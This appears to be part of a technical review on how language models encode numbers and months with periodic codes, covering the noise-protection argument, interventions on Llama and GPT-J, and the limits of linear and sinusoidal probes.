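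Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't cover what language models do beyond counting words. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. But their results suggest that a periodic code may simply reflect regularities in text, a third possible origin besides noise protection and ease of shifting. A model could still use such a code, so knowing its origin doesn't settle whether the model uses it.

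Separability is also less informative for months than for numbers. Each last digit belongs to a hundred different numbers, so a probe has to rely on something those numbers share. The twelve months are just twelve points in a space of thousands of dimensions, and these are almost always separable, however they are arranged. Evidence that the model uses a periodic code for months therefore has to come from experiments on how it uses their representations.

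### Llama has a month circle but adds in base ten

Llama 3.1 8B also has a month circle, but Feucht and colleagues give several reasons to think the model adds months as ordinary numbers instead of rotating around the circle.

Llama's errors are one piece of evidence against rotation, which would be equally easy from any starting month. On questions with gaps of up to 24 months, Llama was always correct when the starting month's number plus the gap came to 12 or less, but only 55 percent of the time when the sum was higher. Weekdays and hours showed the same pattern. Llama had often computed the right sum even when it got a month question wrong. When Feucht and colleagues moved part of the activation into an addition prompt, the right sum appeared in 63 percent of cases.

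To locate the addition, they searched for small subspaces whose contents could be swapped between two prompts to change the answer predictably. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the subspace for the starting month worked in over 90 percent of cases. Just after the MLP, the success rate had dropped by about 80 percentage points, and a subspace for the answer had appeared. A probe couldn't reliably find a month circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

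The circles that do take part in the addition have periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these periods on sums like 8 + 5, and the same probes found circles in prompts about months, weekdays and hours. The 28 neurons they identified in layer 18 respond periodically to the inputs. One of these neurons multiplies two signals. The first is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is strong when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5.

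Silencing these 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, and on questions about months from 81 to 37 percent. Silencing all the other neurons in that MLP, which make up more than 99 percent of it, left accuracy at 86 percent on addition and 78 percent on months. Silencing the two neurons with period 2 made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as one would expect if those neurons supply the remainder modulo 2.

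The steering experiments are weaker evidence. They used greatly enlarged circles, and steering failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January". Goodfire, the interpretability company that took part in the study, concludes in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that "the proof is in the steering", but in a footnote it calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because of the enlarged circles. Llama also seems to number weekdays with an offset of about four, so that Monday is 5, and Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this. They studied only one model and did not investigate how the later layers turn 14 into February.

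### What evidence of use requires

The first step in showing that a model uses a periodic code is to test separability: a linear probe should recover the remainder from individual activations, including those for numbers left out of its training data. The LSTM's embeddings fail this test despite their large peak. A later layer could still extract a remainder that no linear probe can find, as the number line with B = 10 illustrates, so the failure doesn't rule out a usable code, but it does mean that the peak is not evidence of one.

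Intervention is necessary because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The most informative interventions change one period and leave the others alone, because they test a prediction specific to periodic codes. Silencing the two period-2 neurons comes close to this. Replacing a whole activation is less specific, because it changes the number's approximate size and all of its phases. The large interventions by Levy and Geva and by Feucht and colleagues produced activations that may never occur in normal use, so the model's response to them may not show how it normally works.

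The last requirement is a component that reads the code, such as a neuron or attention head whose response depends on the phase. Without one, an intervention can show that the information in some subspace matters, but its periodic form could be incidental. The main cases meet these requirements to different degrees:

| Code | Separability | Intervention | Component that reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
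| LSTM number embeddings | No | None | None known |
| Number helix in GPT-J | Yes | Patching works | Neurons with periodic inputs, but how they combine two numbers is unknown |
| Circles for sums in Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Silencing neurons works, steering needs enlarged circles | Unknown for the layers that turn the sum into an answer |
| Month circle in Llama models | Yes, but uninformative | Moving the input month works | Unknown |

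Kantamneni and Tegmark provide evidence that GPT-J uses a periodic code, because their fitted helix kept most of the activation's effect on the answer. In Llama, the responses of the 28 neurons depend on remainders of the numbers being added, which strengthens the case that the model uses a periodic code for its inputs. The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku are still the most completely traced example of components that read a curved code, but the code they read, for character count, is unimodal.

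## Does the noise argument hold inside a language model?

The noise argument holds only partly inside a language model. A code with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 can preserve an exact number through noise that would obscure it on a line or a single circle, but it protects the last digit much better than the tens digit. As noise grows, the typical error is to be off by ten. A transformer also lacks the feedback that removes noise from a grid code in an attractor network, although other mechanisms may remove some of it. Nobody seems to have tested the argument directly by adding noise to a model's number code and recording the errors in its answers.

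### Where noise comes from when nothing is random

Even when a language model runs without randomness, noise means any deviation of an activation from the vector that represents the value. This noise has several sources, and a periodic code helps with only some of them.

One source of noise is interference between features. Researchers commonly assume that models store more features than the residual stream has dimensions (superposition). The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature adds a little to what later layers read along the others (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*). Suppose 100 features of length 1 are active in random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the size of GPT-J's. Two random directions typically overlap by 1/64, so together the features add about 10/64, or 0.16,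 along any given direction. Most of this interference pushes a number off its curve, which is the kind of error a good code can correct.

Rounding matters less at ordinary precision. The 16-bit format bfloat16 changes each entry by at most 0.4 percent. If the stream is 50 times as long as a number code of length 2, this rounding adds an error of only about 0.006 per dimension. Rounding the same stream to 16 evenly spaced levels within three standard deviations of zero would add about 0.17. But quantized models usually compress the weights and keep the stream at higher precision. Štefánik and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues (2024), who found that numerical precision affected arithmetic performance, so small rounding errors may add up over a computation.

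Imprecise estimates are a different problem. Gurnee and colleagues take the five-character error of their early probes in Claude 3.5 Haiku as a sign of "intrinsic noise" in the character count. If the model estimates 45 characters when there are 42, the activation can lie exactly on the curve at 45, and no decoder can detect the error from the code alone.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, blame errors in addition on this kind of noise. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems with three ten-digit numbers each. The model writes the answer from left to right, so each digit depends on a carry from columns it has not yet written. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the sums of the columns to the right, the carry is the whole part of

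Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so Φ is 1.51 and the carry into the hundreds is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model holds a noisy estimate of Φ and gets the carry wrong when noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. With a noise level of 0.1, this would almost never happen when Φ is 1.51, but it would happen about 31 percent of the time when Φ is 1.95.

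They attribute the noise partly to attention spread over long contexts and partly to the limited precision of superposition, and report that the model's errors follow the predicted pattern. However, they inferred the noise from those errors and did not measure it directly or add any themselves. Noise in the estimate of Φ also moves the value along its curve, so a better code for Φ wouldn't remove that noise.

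Finally, some deviations are permanent because the model learned an imprecise embedding. In Llama 3 1B, Kadlčík and colleagues' sinusoidal probe misread the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999. Of these, only 4 occurs in their addition problems, where it appears in about 0.4 percent of problems but 4.6 percent of the model's errors. Subtraction doesn't show the same excess, since 4, 977 and 999 appear in about 0.6 percent of subtraction problems and 0.4 percent of the errors.

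Kadlčík and colleagues then adjusted the four embeddings to fit the sinusoidal pattern of the others. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent, and on multiplications from 8.5 to 7.7 percent. This is some evidence that deviations from the pattern cause errors, but it comes from four tokens in one model. OLMo 2 32B gets only 0.05 percent of additions wrong even though its embeddings have little of the pattern, so a clean pattern in the embeddings isn't necessary for accurate addition. The model may still build a periodic code in later layers.

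### How well do four circles protect 47?

A small calculation shows what the periods found in language models can do against noise. Place the numbers from 0 to 99 on four circles of radius 1, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Every number then has a vector of length 2. Two numbers that differ by d are at a distance D from each other, where

D² = 4[sin²(πd/2) + sin²(πd/5) + sin²(πd/10) + sin²(πd/100)].

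For d = 10, the first three terms are zero and D is 0.62, the smallest distance between any two numbers. Neighbours such as 47 and 48 are 2.40 apart because they differ on all four circles.

If we add independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the vector for 47, a decoder can estimate the number by choosing the one whose vector is nearest to the noisy vector. The table compares this code with three others whose vectors have length at most 2. The first is a line from −2 to 2, the second is a single circle of radius 2, and the third has four circles of radius 1 with periods 100, 50, 33⅓ and 25, which form a rippled curve like the one for character counts. The typical error is the root-mean-square error.

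| Code | Closest pair | Exact at noise 0.1 | Typical error at 0.1 | Exact at noise 0.3 | Typical error at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.04 | 16% | 2.5 | 5% | 7.4 |
| One circle | 0.13 | 47% | 0.8 | 17% | 2.4 |
| Periods 2, 5, 10, 100 | 0.62 | 99.8% | 0.4 | 70% | 5.7 |
| Periods 100, 50, 33⅓, 25 | 0.34 | 91% | 0.3 | 43% | 0.9 |

At a noise level of 0.1, the decimal periods recover 47 almost every time, while the line usually fails. At 0.3, the decimal periods still give the exact number most often, but their typical error is more than twice that of the single circle. The decimal code and the single circle have equal typical errors at a noise level of about 0.12. Above that, the decimal code is more often exactly right but further off when it is wrong. This is the threshold effect again, as over 99 percent of the decimal code's errors at 0.3 are multiples of ten.

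The rippled curve has the smallest typical error at both noise levels, but it is exactly right less often than the decimal code, so the better code depends on the task. An addition that is off by one is as wrong as one that is off by ten, so the decimal code should suit addition better. When a model decides whether a word fits on a line, being off by one character often doesn't matter, but being off by ten usually does. The codes that researchers found for numbers and character counts are consistent with this difference between the tasks, but that doesn't prove that noise is the reason models use them.

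The result rests on the simplifying assumptions that the circles are equally large, that there is no straight component, and that the decoder is given every vector exactly. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circles' sizes roughly increase with their periods. This should help, because the circle of period 100 is the weak point. If its radius is 1.5 and the other three shrink to 0.76 to keep the total length at 2, the closest pair is 0.93 apart. The typical error at a noise level of 0.3 then falls from 5.7 to about 3.5, which is still larger than the single circle's error.

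A straight component mainly helps at the ends of the range. On the circles alone, 7 is as close to 97 as it is to 17, because it is 10 steps from each around the circle of period 100. Adding a component that runs from −1 to 1 increases the distance between 7 and 97 from 0.62 to 1.92, but increases the distance between 7 and 17 only from 0.62 to 0.65.

### The tens digit has no backup

The grid-code argument relies on spare capacity, and the decimal periods provide it only for the last digit. The circle of period 10 already determines that digit, and the circles of periods 2 and 5 determine it again, because parity and the remainder modulo 5 together identify it. Adding these two circles raises the minimum distance between numbers with different last digits from 0.62 to 2.24.

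Only the circle of period 100 encodes the tens digit. If noise rotates it by more than 18 degrees, the decoder moves to the next multiple of ten and can't detect the mistake from the other circles.

A model that needed only to protect numbers from noise would do better with coprime periods like 7, 8, 9 and 11, which corrected a faulty residue of 40, than with the decimal periods. On four circles of radius 1, these coprime periods keep all the numbers from 0 to 99 at least 1.34 apart, more than twice as far as the decimal periods do. At a noise level of 0.3, the decoder would recover the exact number over 90 percent of the time with the coprime periods, compared with 70 percent with the decimal ones. The decimal periods must have some other advantage, perhaps that they match written digits.

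GPT-J may have a weak backup for the tens digit of its answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many of the model's influential neurons raise and lower the scores of candidate answers with a period of about 200, perhaps to separate answers of 0–99 from answers of 100–198. But adding a circle of that period to the calculation would only increase the distance between numbers ten apart from 0.62 to 0.69.

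Nearly three quarters of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers are exactly ten too high or too low, as predicted. This supports the geometry of the code more than noise as the cause, because any disturbance that slightly favours the wrong candidate, including a constant bias, would also produce errors of ten. Random noise should produce errors of +10 and −10 about equally often, but GPT-J's wrong answers are more often too low.

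### Adding on a line

Kantamneni and Tegmark came closest to testing whether periodic codes make addition more reliable. They conjecture that the Clock method works as an error-correcting code, because a model that added numbers along a line would need to represent them extremely precisely.

To check this, they took GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99 after the first layer, reduced them to 50 dimensions with PCA and fitted a line. The line fit closely, with an R² of 0.997. They then added the positions of two numbers on the line and counted the result as correct if the nearest position was that of the right answer. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 percent.

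The low score follows almost directly from the R², which is close to 1 but not high enough for exact arithmetic. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6. Adding two numbers with errors of that size raises the typical error to about 2.2, which puts the sum within one half of the correct answer only about 18 percent of the time.

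The experiment shows that this line alone is too imprecise, but it doesn't show that the circles make GPT-J accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared a simple calculation on one component with the entire model, which can use everything in its activations. They did not run the fairer comparison of adding the same numbers on the fitted circles with the same decoder. They call the result preliminary and leave open whether language models have error-correcting codes like those of grid cells.

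### What a fault-tolerant network needs

Zlokapa and colleagues show what a neural network would need to get the full benefit of a grid code. Their design replaces each neuron of an ordinary network with a small circuit of noisy neurons, called a logical neuron. This circuit receives phases from earlier circuits, and its decoder has one unit for every possible value. Each unit adds up the evidence for its value from all the phases, and a threshold leaves only the unit with the most evidence active. An encoder then applies the neuron's function and turns the result back into phases for the next circuit.

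This repeated decoding and encoding stops errors from accumulating. As a demonstration, Zlokapa and colleagues simulated a circuit that multiplies two 2-bit binary numbers with noisy neurons. If σ is the noise in each neuron, the number of periods needed to keep a logical neuron's failure rate at ε is approximately

M ≈ e^(aσ²)(1 + 2σ²) log(1/ε),

where a is a constant. Lowering the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore only doubles the number of periods, but the number rises very steeply with the noise.

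The design requires periods that are coprime and much shorter than the range in use, and a range much smaller than the product of the periods. The decimal periods, which share factors and together repeat after 100, meet none of these conditions. The noise in the design is also independent from neuron to neuron, whereas one interfering feature in a language model can disturb several circles at once.

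A transformer could still carry out a similar correction if some of its MLP neurons detected a particular number and wrote a clean copy of that number's code back into the residual stream. With dozens of layers, a model could do this many times in one forward pass. Kantamneni and Tegmark found neurons that read the helix and neurons that promote answers, but they didn't show that any neurons restore a disturbed helix.

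### Substitutes for an attractor

An attractor network applies the same correction repeatedly until its state settles. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers with different weights, so it can't settle in this way. Other processes in a transformer could provide some of the same correction.

The sharpening of the character count over the early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku is a possible example of error correction, though much of the improvement seems to come from new evidence rather than redundancy in the code. The attention heads in the second layer read the token lengths again and combine them with the first estimate. Unlike error correction, new evidence can fix an estimate that was wrong but lay on the curve.

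Attention can also suppress small errors, because the softmax function makes each token's weight proportional to the exponential of its score. On a rippled curve, a count is slightly similar to some distant counts. If the right match scores 10 and one of these false matches scores 2, the right one gets about 3,000 times as much weight. Gurnee and colleagues say this makes the model robust to the ripples. However, the softmax only sets how much attention reads from each token, and doesn't remove noise from the vectors it reads. If noise raises a wrong score above the right one, the softmax will amplify the mistake.

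Writing down a number is the closest thing a language model has to Zlokapa and colleagues' decoder. When the model outputs the token "85", it discards the small deviations in the activation that led to it, and the next step starts from the token's learned embedding, without that noise. Suppose each step of a ten-step calculation adds noise of 0.1 to the four-circle code. Without correction, the total noise is 0.32 and the decoder finds the exact number about 67 percent of the time. If the model writes the number down after each step, all ten results are right about 98 percent of the time.

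But a token protects a value only after the model has written it, and it protects a wrong value just as well. Within a single forward pass, models seem to lose correct results. Štefánik and colleagues checked whether a sinusoidal probe could read the right answer at any layer of Llama 3.2 3B on problems the model got wrong. It could for 57 percent of the subtraction errors and 26 percent of the multiplication errors. Probing many layers gives the probe many chances to be right, but with 1,000 possible answers, luck is unlikely to explain so many successes. The later layers evidently don't always preserve a correct result, whereas an effective error-correcting system should.

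### Activation plateaus

The most direct evidence that language models resist noise comes from experiments that disturb their activations. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) proposed in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* that real activations should lie on plateaus, where small disturbances hardly change the output.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for such plateaus in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They changed the activation after the first layer in small steps from prompt A's to prompt B's. For unrelated prompts, the output at first stayed close to A's, then changed abruptly and stayed close to B's. In untrained models, the output changed gradually. The jump became sharper with more training and was sharper in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results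 in other model families, but not in Gemma.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that these plateaus occur around real activations but not around random points drawn from the same overall distribution. This suggests that the model has learned to pull activations back towards familiar ones, which a number code would need.

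For neighbouring numbers, however, the plateaus may be too wide. When Janiak and colleagues used similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", their smallest model's output changed almost evenly between one and the other. They conclude that similar prompts probably share a plateau. The contrast between similar and different prompts was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. If 47 and 48 share a plateau, nothing would pull a value between them back to either. But the two numbers lead to different answers in arithmetic, so they could have separate plateaus, as weekdays seem to have in Llama 3.1 8B.

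Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim asked whether plateaus protect some directions more than others. If a model corrects interference, it should respond to disturbances along real features and ignore disturbances that are mixtures of features. They rotated activations at an early layer of six models and measured how far they could go before the output near the end of the network changed substantially. They described the response to a disturbance v as a function of

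Σᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ·v|^p,

where each fᵢ is a candidate feature direction and wᵢ its weight. With p = 2, an even mixture of two directions has the same effect as either direction alone, once each is scaled by its own sensitivity. With p above 2, the mixture has to be larger to have that effect.

Some of the directions came from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The median p was 2.3 for these directions and close to 2 for random ones. Directions from dictionary learning gave intermediate values. The effect is consistent across the six models but small. With p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5 percent larger than a pure direction to change the output as much. The true p could be higher, because misaligned directions can lower the measured value. In a small network with known features, p fell from between 3 and 3.4 to between 2.3 and 2.6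 when the tested directions were somewhat misaligned.

This kind of correction might not suit a circle, because keeping large components along fixed directions and removing small ones would move the phase towards those directions. On the circle of period 100, the number 22 has a cosine of 0.19 and a sine of 0.98. Removing the small cosine would turn 22 into 25. A periodic code needs a correction that restores the distance from the centre without changing the angle.

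Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider another explanation, in which the model moves activations back to a lower-dimensional surface that contains the familiar ones. This would be closer to what an attractor network does with a grid code. Their experiments don't show which explanation is correct and didn't cover numbers, dates or positions.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have added increasing noise to a number or position code in a language model and checked whether the errors follow the predictions. The closest experiments were designed for other purposes. Tiblias and colleagues added noise to show that a model used its code for dates and times. Averaging neighbouring position vectors in GPT-2 was a crude form of quantization, but it is weak evidence about the helix's noise resistance because the model can compute the order of tokens in other ways. Štefánik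 and colleagues steered wrong activations towards the right answer, which is the reverse of a noise test.

Researchers could test this directly by adding noise only within the planes of the circles while a model processes 47 in an addition problem. If the calculation above applies, the answers should be correct up to some noise level and then start to be off by ten, while the last digit should stay correct under much more noise. Adding the same amount of noise in other directions would show how much of the error is specific to the code.

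A sharper test would make the circles contradict each other. For the number 47, an experimenter could turn the period-10 circle by 36 degrees, so that it encodes a last digit of 8, and leave the other circles unchanged. Those circles would still encode an odd number with a remainder of 2 modulo 5. A decoder that combines all the circles would still choose 47. If the model's answer doesn't change, the model must combine the circles in a similar way. If the period-10 circle also returns to 7 in later layers, the model is correcting the code itself.

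## Would linear probes miss a periodic code?

Some linear probes would miss a periodic code, and others would find the value without revealing how the model stores it. A scalar probe detects almost nothing in a code made only of short periods. A classifier probe with one class per value can identify every value, but it can do the same with most other codes. A sinusoidal probe, or a regression that predicts the phase instead of the value, can detect the periods, provided researchers test it on values they left out of training.

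### Three probes on the same four circles

If a model encodes the numbers from 0 to 99 on four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, with no linear component and no noise, a scalar probe has to reconstruct each number from the circles' cosines and sines. Its accuracy depends on how much of the sequence 0, 1, 2, …, 99 can be built from waves with those four periods.

Fourier analysis answers this exactly. The sequence is the sum of its average, 49.5, and waves that complete from 1 to 50 turns over the range. For T above 2, the wave with period T has an amplitude of 1/sin(π/T), and the variance of a wave is half its squared amplitude. The numbers 0 to 99 have a variance of (100² − 1)/12 = 833.25. The share of this variance that a circle of period T explains is therefore

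R² = 1 / (2 · 833.25 · sin²(π/T)).

The wave with period 2 simply alternates between +0.5 and −0.5, so its variance is 0.25. Waves with different periods are uncorrelated over this range, so their shares add up:

| Period | Amplitude | Variance explained | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.8 | 506.8 | 0.608 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0003 |
| All four | | 513.7 | 0.617 |

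The scalar probe reaches an R² of about 0.62. Its typical error is 18, and it does worst at the ends of the range, where it predicts 46 for 0 and 53 for 99. Without the period of 100, R² falls to 0.008, because the short periods carry only the last digit, which barely predicts a number's size. Numbers ending in 0 average 45, and numbers ending in 9 average 54.

A scalar probe recovers even less from a code with coprime periods. With periods of 10 and 11, it can explain at most 1.8 percent of the variance of the numbers from 0 to 109. If language models stored numbers the way grid modules are thought to store position, with no component that spans the whole range, scalar probes would miss the code almost completely.

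A classifier probe does much better on the same four circles. If each value's weight vector is its code vector, the scores are the same sums of cosines as in the Clock's readout. The correct value scores 4 and any other scores at most 3.81, so the probe identifies all 100 numbers.

Linear regression can also detect a periodic code if its targets are the cosine and sine of the phase for one of the code's periods. These are coordinates of the code, so the regression recovers them exactly (R² = 1). It fails for periods the code lacks. With a period of 7, for example, it explains about 1 percent of the variance or less.

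### Does a combinatorial code need a nonlinear decoder?

Dorrell and Whittington argue that picking out one position from a code that represents each position by a combination of cells "is not something that a linear decoder can do". They use this limit to explain why linear objectives yield only one grid module.

A weighted sum of the four circles' coordinates is, on its own, a poor way to detect a single number. Suppose the output should be 1 for the number 47 and 0 for every other number, like an idealized place cell. Building that pattern from waves takes 99 equally important coordinates, and the four circles supply seven of them, so the best weighted sum explains only 7 percent of the variance.

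But a single threshold fixes this. A unit that uses the code vector for 47 as its weights and fires when the weighted sum exceeds 3.9 responds only to 47. An MLP neuron could do this in a single step. *An Efficient Coding Theory for a Dynamic Trajectory Predicts non-Uniform Allocation* (2016) reports a similar result for grid cells. In its model, each readout cell adds up weighted grid-cell spikes, and choosing the most active readout cell gives an error close to that of the best possible decoder.

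One threshold unit can't compute the answer to every yes-or-no question about the value, though. The numbers 7, 57, 27 and 77 all end in 7, so they share the same position on three of the four circles. On the fourth, which has period 100, 7 and 57 cancel, as do 27 and 77. The vectors for 7 and 57 therefore add up to the same total as the vectors for 27 and 77, so no weighted sum can be above a threshold for the first pair but below it for the second.

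Yim, Sadun and colleagues (2021) worked out this limit in *Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs* for place cells that apply a threshold to a weighted sum of grid-cell activity. Such a cell can produce any arrangement of firing fields only over a range that grows as the sum of the grid periods, while the grid code does not repeat within a range equal to their product. With periods of 7, 8, 9 and 11, the sum is 35 and the product is 5,544.

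Much of the disagreement is about the word "linear". In neuroscience, a linear decoder usually outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. Language model researchers also call logistic regression a linear probe, although it ends by picking the class with the highest score. That step provides the nonlinearity that Dorrell and Whittington say is necessary.

### When a scalar probe succeeds and misleads

A scalar probe can also mislead by working well, because a high R² does not show that the model stores a quantity along a line. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the character count lies on a rippled curve in six dimensions, but a scalar probe that Gurnee and colleagues fitted to the residual stream after layer 1 still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985.

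A high R² is weak evidence of a straight line because any curve that keeps moving in roughly one direction also produces a high R². Suppose a model spreads its values evenly over half a circle. The best linear prediction of those values then has an R² of 96/π⁴, or 0.986, which is almost exactly the figure for Haiku. The R² drops to 0.61 only when the arc closes into a full circle.

Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two descriptions either. An R² of 0.985 leaves a typical error of four or five characters, depending on how the counts are distributed, and the 150-class classifier probe has about the same error. The classifier was more useful because Gurnee and colleagues also examined its weights. Six dimensions captured 82 percent of the variance among the 150 weight vectors, and each class's score rose again at counts far from its own, which is the ringing that a rippled curve produces.

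Gurnee and colleagues say that their first attempt to understand the mechanism by probing and patching "turned out poorly". One problem was that they started with one-dimensional regression probes. They also had not yet distinguished the character count from the line width, and did not expect the model to represent the width only at line breaks. Some of their early probes predicted a mixture of quantities that the model keeps separate, which a better kind of probe would not have fixed.

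The number helix has the same problem, because a scalar probe can use its straight component to fit the numbers perfectly, however large the circles are. The table compares four ways of storing the numbers 0 to 99 without noise. It omits a classifier probe with 100 classes because that probe identifies every number in all four.

| Code | Scalar probe (R²) | Classifier probe for the last digit | Regression on the period-10 phase (R²) |
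|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 | Near chance | Below 0.01 |
| Half circle | 0.99 | Near chance | Below 0.01 |
| Four circles | 0.62 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Helix | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

The scalar probe can't distinguish the line from the helix and barely distinguishes either from the half circle. The two short-period probes separate the first two codes from the last two.

A wrong description matters in practice when researchers use a probe's direction to change a model's behaviour. On a half circle, a straight path from one end to the other passes through the centre, where no value lies. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and its predictions for the next number came to match that distribution. They then moved the activations in a straight line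 from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. Halfway, the predicted numbers centred on about 500 but spread much too widely. When they followed the curve of the average activations instead, the spread stayed close to its original value.

### Reading numbers that the probe has never seen

A classifier probe with independent weights for each value can't recognize a value that was missing from its training data. In Kadlčík and colleagues' setup, training would not adjust the weights for such a value, so they would stay as they were randomly initialized.

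The sinusoidal probe avoids this because it computes every value's weights from the same waves, which it can learn from the other numbers. It also has far fewer parameters. In Llama 3.2 1B, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, 1,000 independent weight vectors have about two million parameters, while a sinusoidal probe with 100 waves has about 205,000.

Kadlčík and colleagues also built a probe that ties its weights without sine waves, by computing each number's weights from its binary digits. Like the sinusoidal probe, it can handle numbers it has never seen. The sinusoidal probe consistently did better than this binary probe and both of their scalar probes, so the sinusoidal form matters as well as the tying.

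Štefánik and colleagues extended the comparison to every layer of six models from three families. They took activations from about 700,000 passages of ordinary text and split them so that no number appeared in both the training and test sets. Their own sinusoidal probe and the earlier one both exceeded 80 percent accuracy in all but two cases, and 90 percent in most. The other probes were less accurate.

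In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on those prompts did poorly on ordinary text. Repetitive prompts probably let a probe rely on features unrelated to the number. Much of the earlier evidence about number codes comes from such prompts, so it may not fully apply to natural text.

An unsuitable linear tool can produce a false negative. TunedLens, a widely used method, learns a linear map from each layer's activations to the model's final token scores. Štefánik and colleagues used it to look for the earlier pieces of long numbers. TunedLens recovered these pieces at most about half the time, and never from more than two tokens back, although the sinusoidal probe read the immediately preceding piece almost perfectly.

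They also tested weekdays and months, leaving out one item at a time. In all six models, their probe identified 6 of the 7 weekdays and 11 of the 12 months, compared with 3 to 7 weekdays and 5 to 10 months for the older sinusoidal probe. Their probe missed only the first item in each list. When they reversed the list, it missed the new first item instead, so they suspect that the probe itself fails at the value zero. These figures are each probe's best results on the omitted items, so they are somewhat optimistic. Repeating the test with the weekdays in a shuffled order would show how much of the success depends on their real order.

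A successful sinusoidal probe does not by itself prove that a code is periodic, because a very long wave is almost straight over a short range. If the activations encode the value linearly and also have a constant component, a probe can read every number from 0 to 99 correctly using two waves with a period of 10,000. The evidence for short periods comes from the frequencies the probe learns and from the failure of the scalar probe on the same activations.

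A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, since OLMo 2 32B adds accurately even though the probe does poorly on its embeddings. Kadlčík and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only when researchers already know what structure to expect.

### When a probe can fit any labels

A residual stream can have more dimensions than there are values to distinguish, in which case a probe can fit its training data whatever the activations contain. Regressing n values on p random coordinates gives an average training R² of p/(n − 1), and the fit is perfect for any target once p reaches n − 1. Kantamneni and Tegmark used 50 dimensions for 100 numbers when they fitted a line to GPT-J's activations, so random vectors would have given an R² of about 0.51. Their R² of 0.997 is far higher, but it is less impressive than the same R² would be with two or three dimensions.

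Classifiers have the same problem. According to Cover's theorem, which Yim and colleagues use as their starting point, a threshold unit can produce every possible labelling of a set of patterns if there are no more patterns than dimensions and the patterns have no special structure. With 1,000 number embeddings in 2,048 dimensions, a classifier could learn randomly assigned last digits as perfectly as the real ones.

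A probe has to be tested on numbers left out of its training data, not just on new contexts. If 47 appears in both training and test sentences, the probe can memorize the typical vector for 47 and attach any label to it. Kadlčík and colleagues divided the 1,000 numbers into 20 groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other 19. They repeated the test with random vectors in place of the embeddings, and again with the embeddings shuffled among the numbers. Accuracy was zero both times. Shuffling is the more demanding control because it keeps every property of the original vectors except their connection to the numbers.

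Fu and colleagues tested their residue classifiers on held-out numbers in the same way, averaging over ten splits of the numbers and three training runs. This let them show that such classifiers fail on some embeddings that have clear Fourier peaks.

Omitting isolated numbers can still make the test too easy. If 47 is missing but 46 and 48 are present, any smooth code allows a good guess. Omitting all the numbers from 40 to 49 is more informative. On the four circles, a probe for the last digit would still work, because the same ten last digits occur in all the other groups of ten.

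Another safeguard is the control task, introduced by Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They train the same kind of probe on labels assigned at random, which it can learn only by memorizing them, and define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

For numbers, a suitable control would give each number a random last digit and keep it the same in every sentence. If a probe reaches 95 percent accuracy on the real digits and 90 percent on the random ones, most of its success could be memorization. When Hewitt and Liang studied how models represent parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective, meaning their accuracy fell further on random labels.

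A control works best if it reproduces the shortcut the researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will make a patching experiment succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes outperformed the second control. For numbers, the obvious shortcut is how common a token is, so a researcher could shuffle the last digits among numbers of similar frequency.

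*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the model really encodes the property. But selectivity doesn't measure the shape of the code. A scalar probe on a half circle would be highly selective and still suggest the wrong shape.

### Probes that tile a curve

Researchers can learn the shape of a code by studying how a group of classifier probes relate to one another. Sarfati and colleagues call such a group a linear field probe. In their experiment with normal distributions, they trained classifiers for nine means from 300 to 700. The classifiers' accuracy rose from 87 percent at the first layer to 99 percent at the last.

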